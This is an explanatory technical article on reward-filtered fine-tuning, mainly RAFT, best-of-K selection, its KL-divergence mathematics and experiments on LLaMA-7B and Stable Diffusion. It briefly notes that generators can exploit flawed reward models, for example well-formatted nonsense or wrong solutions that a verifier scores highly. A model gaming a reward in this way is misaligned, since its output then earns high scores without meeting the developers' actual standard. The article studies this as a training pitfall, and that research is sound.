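# Fine-tuning language models and diffusion models on samples selected by a reward model

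## What does it mean to train a model on its own highest-scoring samples?

Reward-filtered fine-tuning is a way to improve a generative model (one that produces text, images or other output) using training data the model generated itself. A developer draws many samples from the model, scores each one with a second network, the reward model, and trains the generative model further on only the highest-scoring samples. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. In April 2023, Dong, Xiong and colleagues applied this procedure to both a language model and an image generator in *RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning).

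The method is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. According to Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, it is among the most widely used and least documented ways of fitting language models to human preferences, with no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well. The name comes from statistics, where someone who cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution can draw from a simpler one and use a test to accept or reject each draw. Here the current model is the simpler distribution, the reward model supplies the test, and good answers are the target. The analogy is loose because the classical procedure sets its acceptance rule so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly, while keeping the best of a handful of samples does not guarantee this.

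### Two kinds of generator

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the example that Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works through, that means 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The software picks a token according to those numbers, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

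log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The logarithm is there for convenience, because sums of logarithms are easier to handle than products of very small probabilities. For example, nine tokens with a probability of 1 in 32,000 each have a joint probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. More importantly, the model gives an exact probability for any text, including text it did not write.

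A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the prompt. To train one, developers add a random amount of noise to a captioned image and adjust the network so that its estimate of a cleaner version comes closer to the correct one. The squared error of that estimate is the denoising loss.

The probability of the finished picture is much harder to compute. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that the usual samplers draw each slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's prediction, so the probability of any single step is easy to compute. But countless sequences of steps could end in the same picture, and its exact probability would have to account for all of them. The denoising loss comes from a bound on that probability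 and doesn't give the exact value. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in diffusion models that write text in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, so the cause is the denoising process rather than anything specific to pictures.

### Fine-tuning, rewards and distance

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a language model, the loss is −log p(y | x), averaged over the examples, and lowering it makes the example answers more probable. Patel points out that the original training uses the same loss on different data. For a diffusion model, lowering the denoising loss on chosen images makes those images more probable.

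A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Its training data usually consist of comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first output to the second:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

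The training loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). If the preferred answer already scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference, so the scores have no natural zero. Reward models can also learn from labels on single samples. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people label each image "good" or "bad" for its match to the prompt, then trained the reward model to predict the label. They reasoned that the criterion is clear enough for prompts as plain as "two green dogs".

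Training against a reward can move a model far from where it started. Patel warns that a reward model that learned only from well-written answers may have picked up on their formatting, and will then give high scores to well-formatted nonsense. The usual measure of the distance between the new model and the old one is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under the new model than under the old. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that stops producing half of its former output, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has moved by log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The KL divergence is asymmetric, so swapping the two models can change its value. In the direction described here, it grows large when the new model often produces something that the old one almost never did, which is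 why Dong and colleagues chose this direction for an optional penalty in their method.

The main alternative to filtering is policy-gradient reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, its simplest form, the model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts a baseline, roughly the score expected at that point. The update then raises the answer's log-probability in proportion to the difference, or lowers it if the difference is negative. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also limit how far an update can move the model, and GRPO uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT after supervised fine-tuning and a round of human rankings.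 Policy-gradient methods need the probability of each sample, which a diffusion model does not supply. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization; Black and colleagues) solves this by treating every denoising step as a separate action with a known Gaussian probability. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to images, as using the same step-by-step probabilities.

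### The loop

Reward-filtered fine-tuning needs none of that machinery. One round runs as follows:

1. Sample: for each prompt in a batch, draw K outputs from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score: run the reward model on every output.
3. Keep: for each prompt, retain the output with the highest score, or the top few, and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune: train the model on the retained outputs with its ordinary loss.

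The next round samples from the model that step 4 produced. Doubling every score would change nothing, since step 3 uses only their order.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and K is 4. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Invented score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Because it is old. | 0.2 | discarded |
| B. Its water escapes into the air. | 1.1 | discarded |
| C. Its starch slowly forms crystals, even in a sealed bag, and a fridge speeds this up. | 2.4 | kept |
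| D. A list of further questions about bread. | −0.9 | discarded |

The developer fine-tunes the model on the prompt paired with answer C, which raises the probability of each token of C given the tokens before it. The developer discards answers A, B and D. They may well become less probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, but the loss has no term that penalises them, and it treats B and D the same although D is far worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 1.3-point gap between C and B corresponds to a 79% chance that a person would prefer C. If the reward model had given B a score of 2.6, the developer would have trained the model on the poorer explanation, and no later step would have caught the mistake.

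Now suppose the prompt is "two green dogs in a city", and the reward model scores how well a picture matches it. A diffusion model generates four pictures from different starting noise, again with invented scores: a single green dog (0.31), two brown dogs (0.28), two green dogs on a street, one with a smeared face (0.83), and two crisp green dogs on a bare lawn (0.64). The developer keeps the street scene. Fine-tuning adds random amounts of fresh noise to it and trains the network to remove that noise when given the prompt. This doesn't require the picture's probability or a record of the steps that produced it, so the same loop can work for both language models and diffusion models. The smeared face also goes into the training data, because the score measured how well the picture matched the prompt, not how well it was drawn.

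### From best-of-K to RAFT

Reward models were used to select samples before models were trained on the selected samples. The appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes drawing K summaries from a model, scoring them and taking the best one, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning "requiring no training". This method, called best-of-K at inference, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so every request requires generating and scoring K samples. Reward-filtered fine-tuning generates and scores the extra samples during training instead. Afterwards, the model needs to generate only one sample per request, though it only approximates the best-of-K choice.

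Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this kind of selection for school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a scoring network ranked highest. This improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. They called the network a verifier, but it was a learned model that estimated the probability that a solution was correct, and its estimates could be wrong. With a generator of 6 billion parameters, accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that sampling more solutions produces more wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

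Two months later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared several uses of human data on one task, answering questions using a text-based web browser. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of answers and used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 sampled answers to each question. Raters preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model and gave only one answer per question, raters preferred its answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and Nakano and colleagues remark that they would not expect imitation alone to exceed 50%.

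The main advantage of filtered samples over human-written data is that people can recognise a good answer without being able to write one. The model can also supply as many candidates as the developer can score. However, human writers can add examples that the model would never have produced, while a filter can only choose among the model's own samples.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model, GPT-J, write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, then used the fine-tuned model to generate reasoning for the next round. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting, whereas RAFT continues from the current one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the fine-tuned GPT-J reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model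 30 times larger. Questions that the model never got right contributed no training data, so Zelikman and colleagues added a second pass in which they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and trained on the resulting reasoning as though there had been no hint.

The filter in STaR is a verifier in the strict sense, a program that checks whether an output is correct, as a unit test does for code. It has no learned preferences to exploit, but it works only where somebody can state what a correct output is, and it lets through correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Nobody can write such a program to pick the better of two consoling replies or two paintings of a cat, so those tasks need a reward model. Zelikman and colleagues also showed that filtering is close to a policy gradient in which correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the wrong ones drop out of the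 update.

Lee and colleagues used a similar loop for images in February 2023. They sampled pictures from Stable Diffusion, trained a reward model on labels marking them good or bad, and fine-tuned the generator with each picture weighted by its predicted reward, so poor pictures counted for less but were not removed. Black and colleagues later treated weighting and filtering as one family of methods, since filtering is equivalent to giving pictures a weight of 1 above a reward threshold and 0 below it.

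RAFT followed in April. Dong and colleagues offered it as a simpler and more stable replacement for PPO. PPO usually keeps four networks in memory at once, while RAFT can load them one at a time. They tested RAFT on the language model LLaMA-7B and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and argued that it would suit any generative model for which a reward model exists. In the abstract, they report improvement in "both reward learning and other automated metrics" for both kinds of model. A higher reward is roughly what one should expect after training a model on samples picked for their high reward. The claim about other metrics is more important to test, because RAFT doesn't select samples by those metrics. It holds only if the samples that the reward model prefers also score better on measures that weren't used to pick them.

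## How does selection change what the model generates?

Picking the best of K samples multiplies the probability of each possible output by a factor that depends only on K and on how the output's reward ranks among everything the model might generate for the same prompt. K and this rank are enough to calculate how strongly a round of selection favours high-reward outputs and how far it moves the output distribution from the starting model. The calculation describes the selected samples, which a model fine-tuned on them only approximates. In RAFT's language experiments, the fine-tuned model fell well short of them.

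### The distribution of the best sample

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model generates output y, and let r(y) be the reward of that output. Let F(r) be the cumulative distribution of the reward, which is the probability that a generated output scores r or less. An output with F(r(y)) = 0.9 is then at the 90th percentile of the model's outputs. We assume for now that no two outputs have the same reward.

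For best-of-K to return y, one of the K draws must be y and the other K − 1 must all score lower. The draws are independent, so for any one position in the batch this has probability p(y) · F(r(y))^(K−1). There are K positions, which gives

p_K(y) = K · p(y) · F(r(y))^(K−1)

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression and builds on it to train a language model to imitate best-of-K. Selection multiplies each output's original probability by K · F^(K−1). The table gives this multiplier at three percentiles and the resulting KL divergence.

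| K | Multiplier at the median | At the 90th percentile | At the 99th percentile | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 0.000000015 | 1.2 | 23.4 | 2.50 |
| 64 | practically 0 | 0.08 | 34.0 | 3.17 |

With K = 8, outputs above roughly the 74th percentile become more probable and all others become less probable. With K = 32, the dividing line is the 89th percentile. A larger K therefore concentrates probability on a smaller group of top outputs. With K = 64, even an output that scores higher than 90% of the alternatives becomes one-twelfth as probable as it was.

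Selecting the best of K samples makes any given output at most K times as likely. If the starting model produces a certain picture once in a million attempts, best-of-8 can return it at most eight times in a million. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning can in principle move further from the starting model.

### How far one round moves the distribution

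The KL divergence from the starting model is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the multiplier:

KL(p_K ‖ p) = ln K + (K − 1) · E[ln F]

The percentile of a randomly drawn output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the percentile of the selected output is the largest of K such numbers. The average of its logarithm is −1/K. Substituting this gives

KL(p_K ‖ p) = ln K − (K − 1)/K

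For K = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats, and for K = 32 it is 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50. Once K is large, each doubling adds about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula doesn't include the reward. For K = 8, a reward model that gave every output a fixed random score would move the distribution by the same 1.20 nats as one that tracked quality perfectly, so we can't tell from the distance alone whether the outputs improved.

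*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the reverse divergence, from the starting model to the selected samples, as K − 1 − ln K. For K = 8, this is 4.92 nats, compared with 1.20 in the other direction. The reverse divergence is larger because selection makes no output more than 8 times as common but almost eliminates poor ones.

Text complicates the formula, because a language model chooses from a countable set of answers and may draw the same one twice. Several papers, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* among them, had used ln K − (K − 1)/K as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound. The exact probability of answer y is

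p_K(y) = F(r(y))^K − F₋(r(y))^K

where F₋ is the share of outputs that score strictly less than y. This is the probability that all K draws score at most r(y), minus the probability that they all score below it.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-K returns the worse one only if all K draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^K. With K = 8, the true KL divergence is 0.67 nats, but the formula gives 1.20. As K grows, the formula's value keeps increasing, while the true value never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the divergence when the model always gives the better output.

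For long answers the discrepancy is negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2K(K − 1)δ nats. If no answer to a prompt is more probable than one in a billion, which is plausible for a paragraph of text, the error for K = 32 is at most 0.000002 nats. The error becomes serious for yes-or-no questions, one-word answers and models that have come to give the same response almost every time. Mroueh extends the upper bound to continuous outputs, such as images from a diffusion model. The bound becomes an equality under conditions that include a continuous and strictly increasing cumulative distribution of the reward.

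Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the starting model at most K/(K + 1) of the time, or 89% for K = 8 and 97% for K = 32. An output wins if it scores higher on the same reward used for selection.

### Repeating the rounds

Suppose the fine-tuned model reproduces the selected distribution perfectly after each round. The best of K draws scores r or less only if all K do, so if a share F(r) of the original model's outputs score r or less, the share after one round is F(r)^K. Each further round raises the share to the power K again, so after T rounds it is F(r)^(K^T), the same as after a single round of best-of-K^T. Sessa and colleagues state this result and build an iterative version of their method on it.

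Two rounds of best-of-8 thus match one round of best-of-64, with a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the starting model, but draw 16 samples per prompt instead of 64. Ten rounds match the best of about 1.07 billion samples. The KL divergence is then about 19.8 nats, so a typical output of the final model is about 400 million times less probable under the starting model.

Sessa and colleagues tested the idea on a model that writes one-sentence news summaries. When they trained it to imitate the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from the fixed starting model, the reward levelled off, sooner when there were fewer samples. When they used the best of 2 or 4 and periodically replaced the starting model with the current one, the reward kept rising. Both versions achieved about the same reward for a given KL divergence. However, their training loss was more complex than the one used in ordinary fine-tuning,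 so the result doesn't apply directly to RAFT.

RAFT changed the model much less than the theory allows. With K = 8 and a sampling temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, Dong and colleagues needed 15 to 18 rounds before the reward stopped rising. If the model fit the selected samples perfectly in every round, 15 rounds would be equivalent to selecting the best of about 35 trillion samples. The trained model's average reward on held-out prompts was 2.14, well above the starting model's 0.77 but below the 2.48 achieved by selecting the best of 8 samples from the starting model. With K = 32 the gap was wider, 2.29 against 3.43. These comparisons are rough because Dong and colleagues tested every model with one fixed sampling configuration, while the best-of-K figures vary with the temperature used to collect the samples.

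Prompt coverage is part of the explanation. The K^T result assumes that every prompt goes through selection in every round. Each RAFT round used 2,048 prompts from a pool of 82,147 and kept one answer per prompt. Eighteen rounds could therefore cover at most 36,864 different prompts, less than half of the pool. Any compounding had to come from the model generalising from one prompt to another, with a single example of each to learn from.

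### How much a larger K can gain

Dong and colleagues give an upper bound on what one round can add to the reward. If all rewards lie in a range of width B, the expected reward of the best of K samples exceeds the model's average by at most

B · √(ln K / 2)

The bound is too loose to predict an actual gain for any K that Dong and colleagues used in their experiments (8, 16 and 32). At K = 8 it already equals 1.02B, and no gain can exceed the full range B. The bound does show that the possible gain grows slowly with K. Increasing K from 8 to 32 quadruples the sampling compute but raises the bound by only 29%. They take this as a reason to run several rounds with a moderate K rather than one round with a very large K.

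Mroueh gives a more informative bound, which ties the gain to the distance travelled. If the rewards of the starting model's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then any model at a given KL divergence from it can gain at most

σ · √(2 · KL)

For normally distributed rewards, the best of 8 samples scores on average 1.42σ above the mean, and the most any method could gain at the same KL divergence (1.20 nats) is 1.55σ. The best of 32 averages 2.07σ, against a bound of 2.23σ. In both cases, best-of-K achieves over 90% of the largest possible gain. This agrees with the experiments that Beirami and colleagues cite, in which best-of-K often gave better results than reinforcement learning for a given KL divergence. Mroueh stresses that a better training algorithm cannot beat the bound. Only a starting model whose rewards have heavier tails,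 meaning it occasionally produces something exceptionally good, could allow a larger gain.

The two results on gains and rounds have opposite implications for the choice of K. With perfect fitting, T rounds of best-of-K use T · K samples per prompt and reach a KL divergence of about T · ln K − 1. The KL divergence per sample is roughly ln K / K, which is highest at K = 3, almost as high at 2 and 4, and less than a third of its peak at 32. By this reasoning, a developer should keep K very small and run many rounds. The final version of BOND uses K = 2.

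Dong and colleagues instead recommend the largest K that the available computing power permits. At a temperature of 0.85, their final rewards were 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 for K of 8, 16 and 32. Larger values also needed fewer rounds, 10 to 12 instead of 15 to 18 at temperature 1.0. A larger K probably helps because, in practice, each round requires a full pass of fine-tuning. If the model captures only part of the available improvement each time, increasing the available improvement lets it gain more per round.

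### Filtering as a regularised reward problem

Best-of-K contains no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, yet it solves a problem that has one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually looks for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r(y)] − α · KL(q ‖ p)

where α sets the price of distance. The solution is the starting distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

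q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute q* into the objective, which becomes α · ln Z − α · KL(q ‖ q*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the maximum lies at q = q*. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use distributions of this form to connect many parts of the field.

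Classical rejection sampling can draw from q* exactly. Generate y from the starting model and accept it with probability

exp((r(y) − r_max)/α)

where r_max is at least as large as any possible reward. The accepted samples then have a density proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/α), because the factor exp(−r_max/α) is the same for all of them and cancels. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate this known result before generalising it.

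The four invented answers about stale bread had scores of 2.4, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.9. With r_max = 3 and α = 1, the acceptance probabilities are 55%, 15%, 6% and 2%, so a developer who drew these answers equally often would keep about one sample in five. With α = 0.25, which allows the model to move further toward high reward, the best answer has a 9% chance and the others practically none, so the developer would keep about one sample in 44. r_max is also hard to find because, as Mroueh notes, a typical reward model ends in a linear layer whose output has no upper limit. Best-of-K avoids both difficulties by keeping exactly one sample from each batch, but it no longer draws from q*.

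Anil and colleagues show what it draws from instead. They group RAFT, best-of-K and similar procedures under the name GRAFT (generalized rejection sampling fine-tuning). Let a(y) be the probability that the procedure keeps y, averaged over the other samples that might be in the batch with it. By Bayes' rule, the accepted samples have the density p(y) · a(y) / Z. This matches the form of q* if the reward is

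r̂(y) = α · ln a(y)

The distribution of accepted samples is therefore the exact solution to the regularised problem with the reshaped reward r̂ in place of r. If a higher reward or rank never reduces a sample's chance of acceptance, r̂ preserves the order of the original rewards.

As mathematics the lemma is close to an identity, since one can write any reweighting of p in this way by taking a logarithm. It doesn't establish that filtering finds the best trade-off between the original reward and distance. Its value lies in making r̂ explicit, so that one can see what a given filter is really optimising. If the developer keeps the top m of K samples for a prompt, a(y) is the probability that at most m − 1 of the other samples score higher than y, and

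r̂(y)/α = ln Σ C(K − 1, j) · F^(K−1−j) · (1 − F)^j, summed over j from 0 to m − 1

Here F stands for F(r(y)), and C(K − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose which j samples score higher. When m = K, the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0, as it should be, because keeping everything changes nothing. When m = 1, only the term with j = 0 remains:

r̂(y)/α = (K − 1) · ln F(r(y))

The paper's text gives the coefficient as M, the number of samples drawn, but its general formula gives M − 1. The two-sample example confirms M − 1, since it correctly gives ln F, which has a coefficient of 1.

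Sessa and colleagues reach the same conclusion for best-of-K, with ln F as the reward and 1/(K − 1) as the weight on the distance penalty. That weight is 1/7 for K = 8 and 1/31 for K = 32. Moving an output from the 1st percentile to the median raises ln F by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the 99th percentile raises it by only 0.68, so best-of-K puts more weight on avoiding bad outputs than on finding outstanding ones. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score has no effect, whereas under exact rejection sampling doubling them is equivalent to halving α. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make best-of-K harder to exploit than the raw reward.

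The formula also shows that the fraction of samples kept doesn't fully determine the strength of the selection. Best-of-10 and the top 10 of 100 both keep one sample in ten. Best-of-10 gives a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the original distribution, and it sometimes returns a mediocre output because the whole batch was mediocre. As the batch grows and the fraction stays at a tenth, selection approaches keeping only samples above the 90th percentile, and the KL divergence approaches ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The top 10 of 100, a setting that Anil and colleagues used for images, gives a KL divergence between these two values.

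### Why this matters for diffusion models

Reinforcement learning can solve the regularised problem directly for a language model. The training code estimates the KL divergence from the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to each sampled answer, and subtracts it from the reward. For diffusion models, the probability of a finished image is intractable to compute, and so is the marginal KL, which is the KL divergence between two models' distributions over finished images.

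Fan and colleagues therefore penalise a substitute in DPOK, their policy-gradient method for diffusion models. They prove that if both models start from the same distribution of noise,

KL(finished images) ≤ sum over steps of the expected KL(one denoising step)

The right-hand side is the trajectory KL, which is easy to compute. When the two models' Gaussians for a step have the same variance, the KL divergence for that step is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance.

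The trajectory KL can be much larger than the marginal KL. For example, a generator might begin with either a red or a blue sketch, each half of the time, and then paint over it so thoroughly that the finished picture doesn't depend on the sketch. If training makes it always begin in blue, the distribution of finished pictures stays the same, so the marginal KL is zero, but the trajectory KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A penalty on the trajectory KL would discourage this change even though it doesn't affect the distribution of finished pictures.

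Anil and colleagues describe a further problem, which earlier work named initial value function bias. Some starting noise tends to lead to better images. Reweighting whole trajectories by their reward would draw this noise more often, but the sampler always draws its noise from the same Gaussian. A model trained with the trajectory penalty can only reweight among trajectories that start from the same noise, so its finished images don't follow q*.

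Selection avoids these problems because it compares only finished images. The accepted images follow p_K, and their marginal KL from the starting model is ln K − (K − 1)/K when rewards don't tie. For the best of 8 images, this is 1.20 nats, and a developer can calculate it without computing the probability of any image. Anil and colleagues regard this as the main reason to use selection with diffusion models, and they extend the argument to partly denoised images in a variant called P-GRAFT.

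It is less clear how much the choice of penalty matters in practice. Fan and colleagues report that theirs helps prevent the loss of image quality caused by training on reward alone, and *DLPO* (2024) reuses their objective to fine-tune a diffusion model that generates speech. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) leaves the penalty out, citing an earlier finding that it made no difference to final performance. Anil and colleagues cite evidence that training without the penalty becomes unstable at large scale and that training with the trajectory version gives worse results. However, they are arguing for their own alternative, and the mathematical advantage of the marginal KL doesn't by itself guarantee better images.

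### From the accepted samples to the trained model

These results describe p_K, the distribution of accepted samples, rather than the network a developer fits to them. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model minimises the average of −log q(y) over those samples, where q is the model in training. This is equivalent to minimising KL(p_K ‖ q). With unlimited samples and a network flexible enough to represent any distribution, q would equal p_K at the minimum. A real network can only approximate p_K, and the loss penalises it heavily for giving very little probability to something in the selected set, but much less for leaving probability on outputs that selection has nearly eliminated. The fitted model therefore tends to spread more widely than the samples it learned from.

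On their summarisation task with K = 8, Sessa and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on the selected summaries with a policy-gradient loss that minimises the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p_K), and with an equal mixture of the two losses. Ordinary fine-tuning produced summaries with lower reward percentiles than the other two methods. The mixture reached about the same percentiles as the policy-gradient loss and came close to p_K by both measures of distance. At least in that experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lost some of the benefit of selection, and a different loss recovered it from the same starting model and reward.

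Diffusion models add another approximation, because the denoising loss only bounds −log q(y). Fan and colleagues prove a version of this bound for images weighted by their rewards. They also use the bound to keep the fine-tuned model closer to the starting one, by adding a constant γ to every weight, which deliberately weakens the selection. If a filter gives accepted images a weight of 1 and rejected images a weight of 0, setting γ to 0.25 would make each rejected image count a fifth as much as an accepted one.

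The KL divergence between the trained model and the original can thus be larger or smaller than ln K − (K − 1)/K. For text, developers can estimate it by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the trained model's answers, as Dong and colleagues did from round to round. For images, they can compute only the trajectory KL, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images and may be much larger.

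## How is the method applied to a language model?

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on chat replies from the HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). Each entry contains the beginning of a conversation and two possible replies, one of which a person preferred. In one entry, a user wants a girlfriend to cook more often. The preferred reply is a suggestion to tell her how much the user enjoys her cooking, while the rejected one is a question about "more harmonious interactions".

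They first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies from 112,000 entries, making one pass through the data. They then trained a reward model on the pairs, starting from the 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA-3B. On validation pairs, it gave the preferred reply the higher score about 75% of the time. A reward model with 13 billion parameters reached 82%, but PPO, their comparison method, ran out of memory with larger reward models, so they used the smaller one for both methods. Under this reward model, the average score is −0.44 for replies from the original LLaMA-7B, 0.77 for replies from the fine-tuned version, and 1.87 for the preferred replies in the dataset.

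Each round of RAFT uses a new batch of 2,048 prompts. The model generates K replies to each prompt, each limited to 128 tokens, and is then fine-tuned for two epochs on the best reply to each prompt. With K = 32, a round generates 65,536 replies and keeps only 2,048. Replies from earlier rounds are not reused. A run is considered finished when the reward has stayed at about the same level for three rounds in a row.

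### K and the sampling temperature

The table gives the results on 4,608 held-out prompts. Distinct-2 measures diversity as the number of different two-word sequences in the replies divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| Temperature | K | Final reward | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.77 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2.20 | 0.230 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.18 | 0.237 |
| 0.85 | 16 | 2.25 | 0.239 |
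| 0.85 | 32 | 2.33 | 0.245 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.14 | 0.263 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 2.29 | 0.258 |

Raising K from 8 to 32 adds about 0.15 to the final reward at either temperature. At temperature 1.0, this lengthened a full run only from 5 hours to 7.05 hours. Each round took roughly twice as long, but the run needed about a third fewer rounds.

The temperature λ controls how varied the sampled replies are. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/λ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 88% and 12%. Temperatures below 1 therefore shift probability towards the more likely tokens.

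Lower temperatures gave better training examples at the start. The best of 8 replies from the starting model had an average reward of 3.41 at temperature 0.7, against 2.48 at temperature 1.0. After training, however, the two models' rewards differed by only 0.06. Dong and colleagues found that the model trained at 0.7 scored much lower on test prompts than on training prompts, and they suggest that more varied samples help the model generalise.

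Low temperatures also reduce diversity, even if the developer picks replies at random. A model that perfectly imitated samples drawn at temperature 0.7 would learn their sharper probabilities, and sampling from it at 0.7 would sharpen them again. After ten such rounds, each original token probability would be raised to a power of about 35. The measured loss of diversity is far smaller, but in the expected direction. Distinct-2 fell below its starting value at 0.7 and rose above it at 1.0.

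Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the replies remain coherent, with a larger K to make up for the lower reward. They warn that above 1.0 their starting model may produce random symbols. The right temperature depends on the model and its stage of training. In the report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta found that 1.2 to 1.3 worked best when sampling 10 to 100 outputs from a model that had already gone through preference training. It therefore recommends readjusting the temperature as training proceeds.

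### Ranking within a prompt or across prompts

RAFT uses local ranking for text because the Bradley–Terry loss compares only scores for the same prompt. The reward model could therefore add 5 points to every reply about cooking and none to replies about law without changing its training loss. Local ranking cancels this offset because it compares only replies to the same prompt. In global ranking, the developer generates one reply per prompt and keeps the top 1/K of the whole batch, which could fill the training set with replies about cooking, including poor ones. Dong and colleagues consider global ranking more sample-efficient, but only where scores for different prompts are comparable.

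### The optional KL term

A developer who wants to keep the model close to its starting point can subtract a penalty from each score before ranking:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [p_current(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]

The logarithm is positive for replies that have become more probable since training began. With β = 0.1, a reply that scores 0.5 points above the next-best reply ranks below it if its log-ratio is more than 5 nats higher. In the first round the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero for every reply.

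With K = 8 and temperature 1.0, the final reward was 2.14 without the penalty, 2.09 with β = 0.005, 2.04 with β = 0.01 and 2.03 with β = 0.1. Larger coefficients kept the model closer to its starting point but barely changed perplexity or diversity. PPO, however, needs such a penalty to keep its text fluent. In RAFT, the penalty therefore serves to limit how far the model moves, and it requires running both models on every sampled reply to obtain the probabilities.

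### Cost compared with PPO

PPO uses four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and a critic, which estimates the expected reward. RAFT can load one network at a time because it generates, scores and trains in separate stages. A developer who has enough memory to fine-tune a model can therefore also run RAFT on it. The separate stages also let developers use any software that speeds up text generation. Dong and colleagues mention that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, could make generation two to three times as fast.

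On the same eight graphics cards, RAFT took 5 to 7 hours and the fastest PPO configuration took about 8.7. RAFT updated all the weights, but PPO ran out of memory even at half precision, so Dong and colleagues trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Each LoRA update takes less computation but is restricted in what it can change, so these runs don't show how quickly PPO would have trained the full model or what reward it would have reached.

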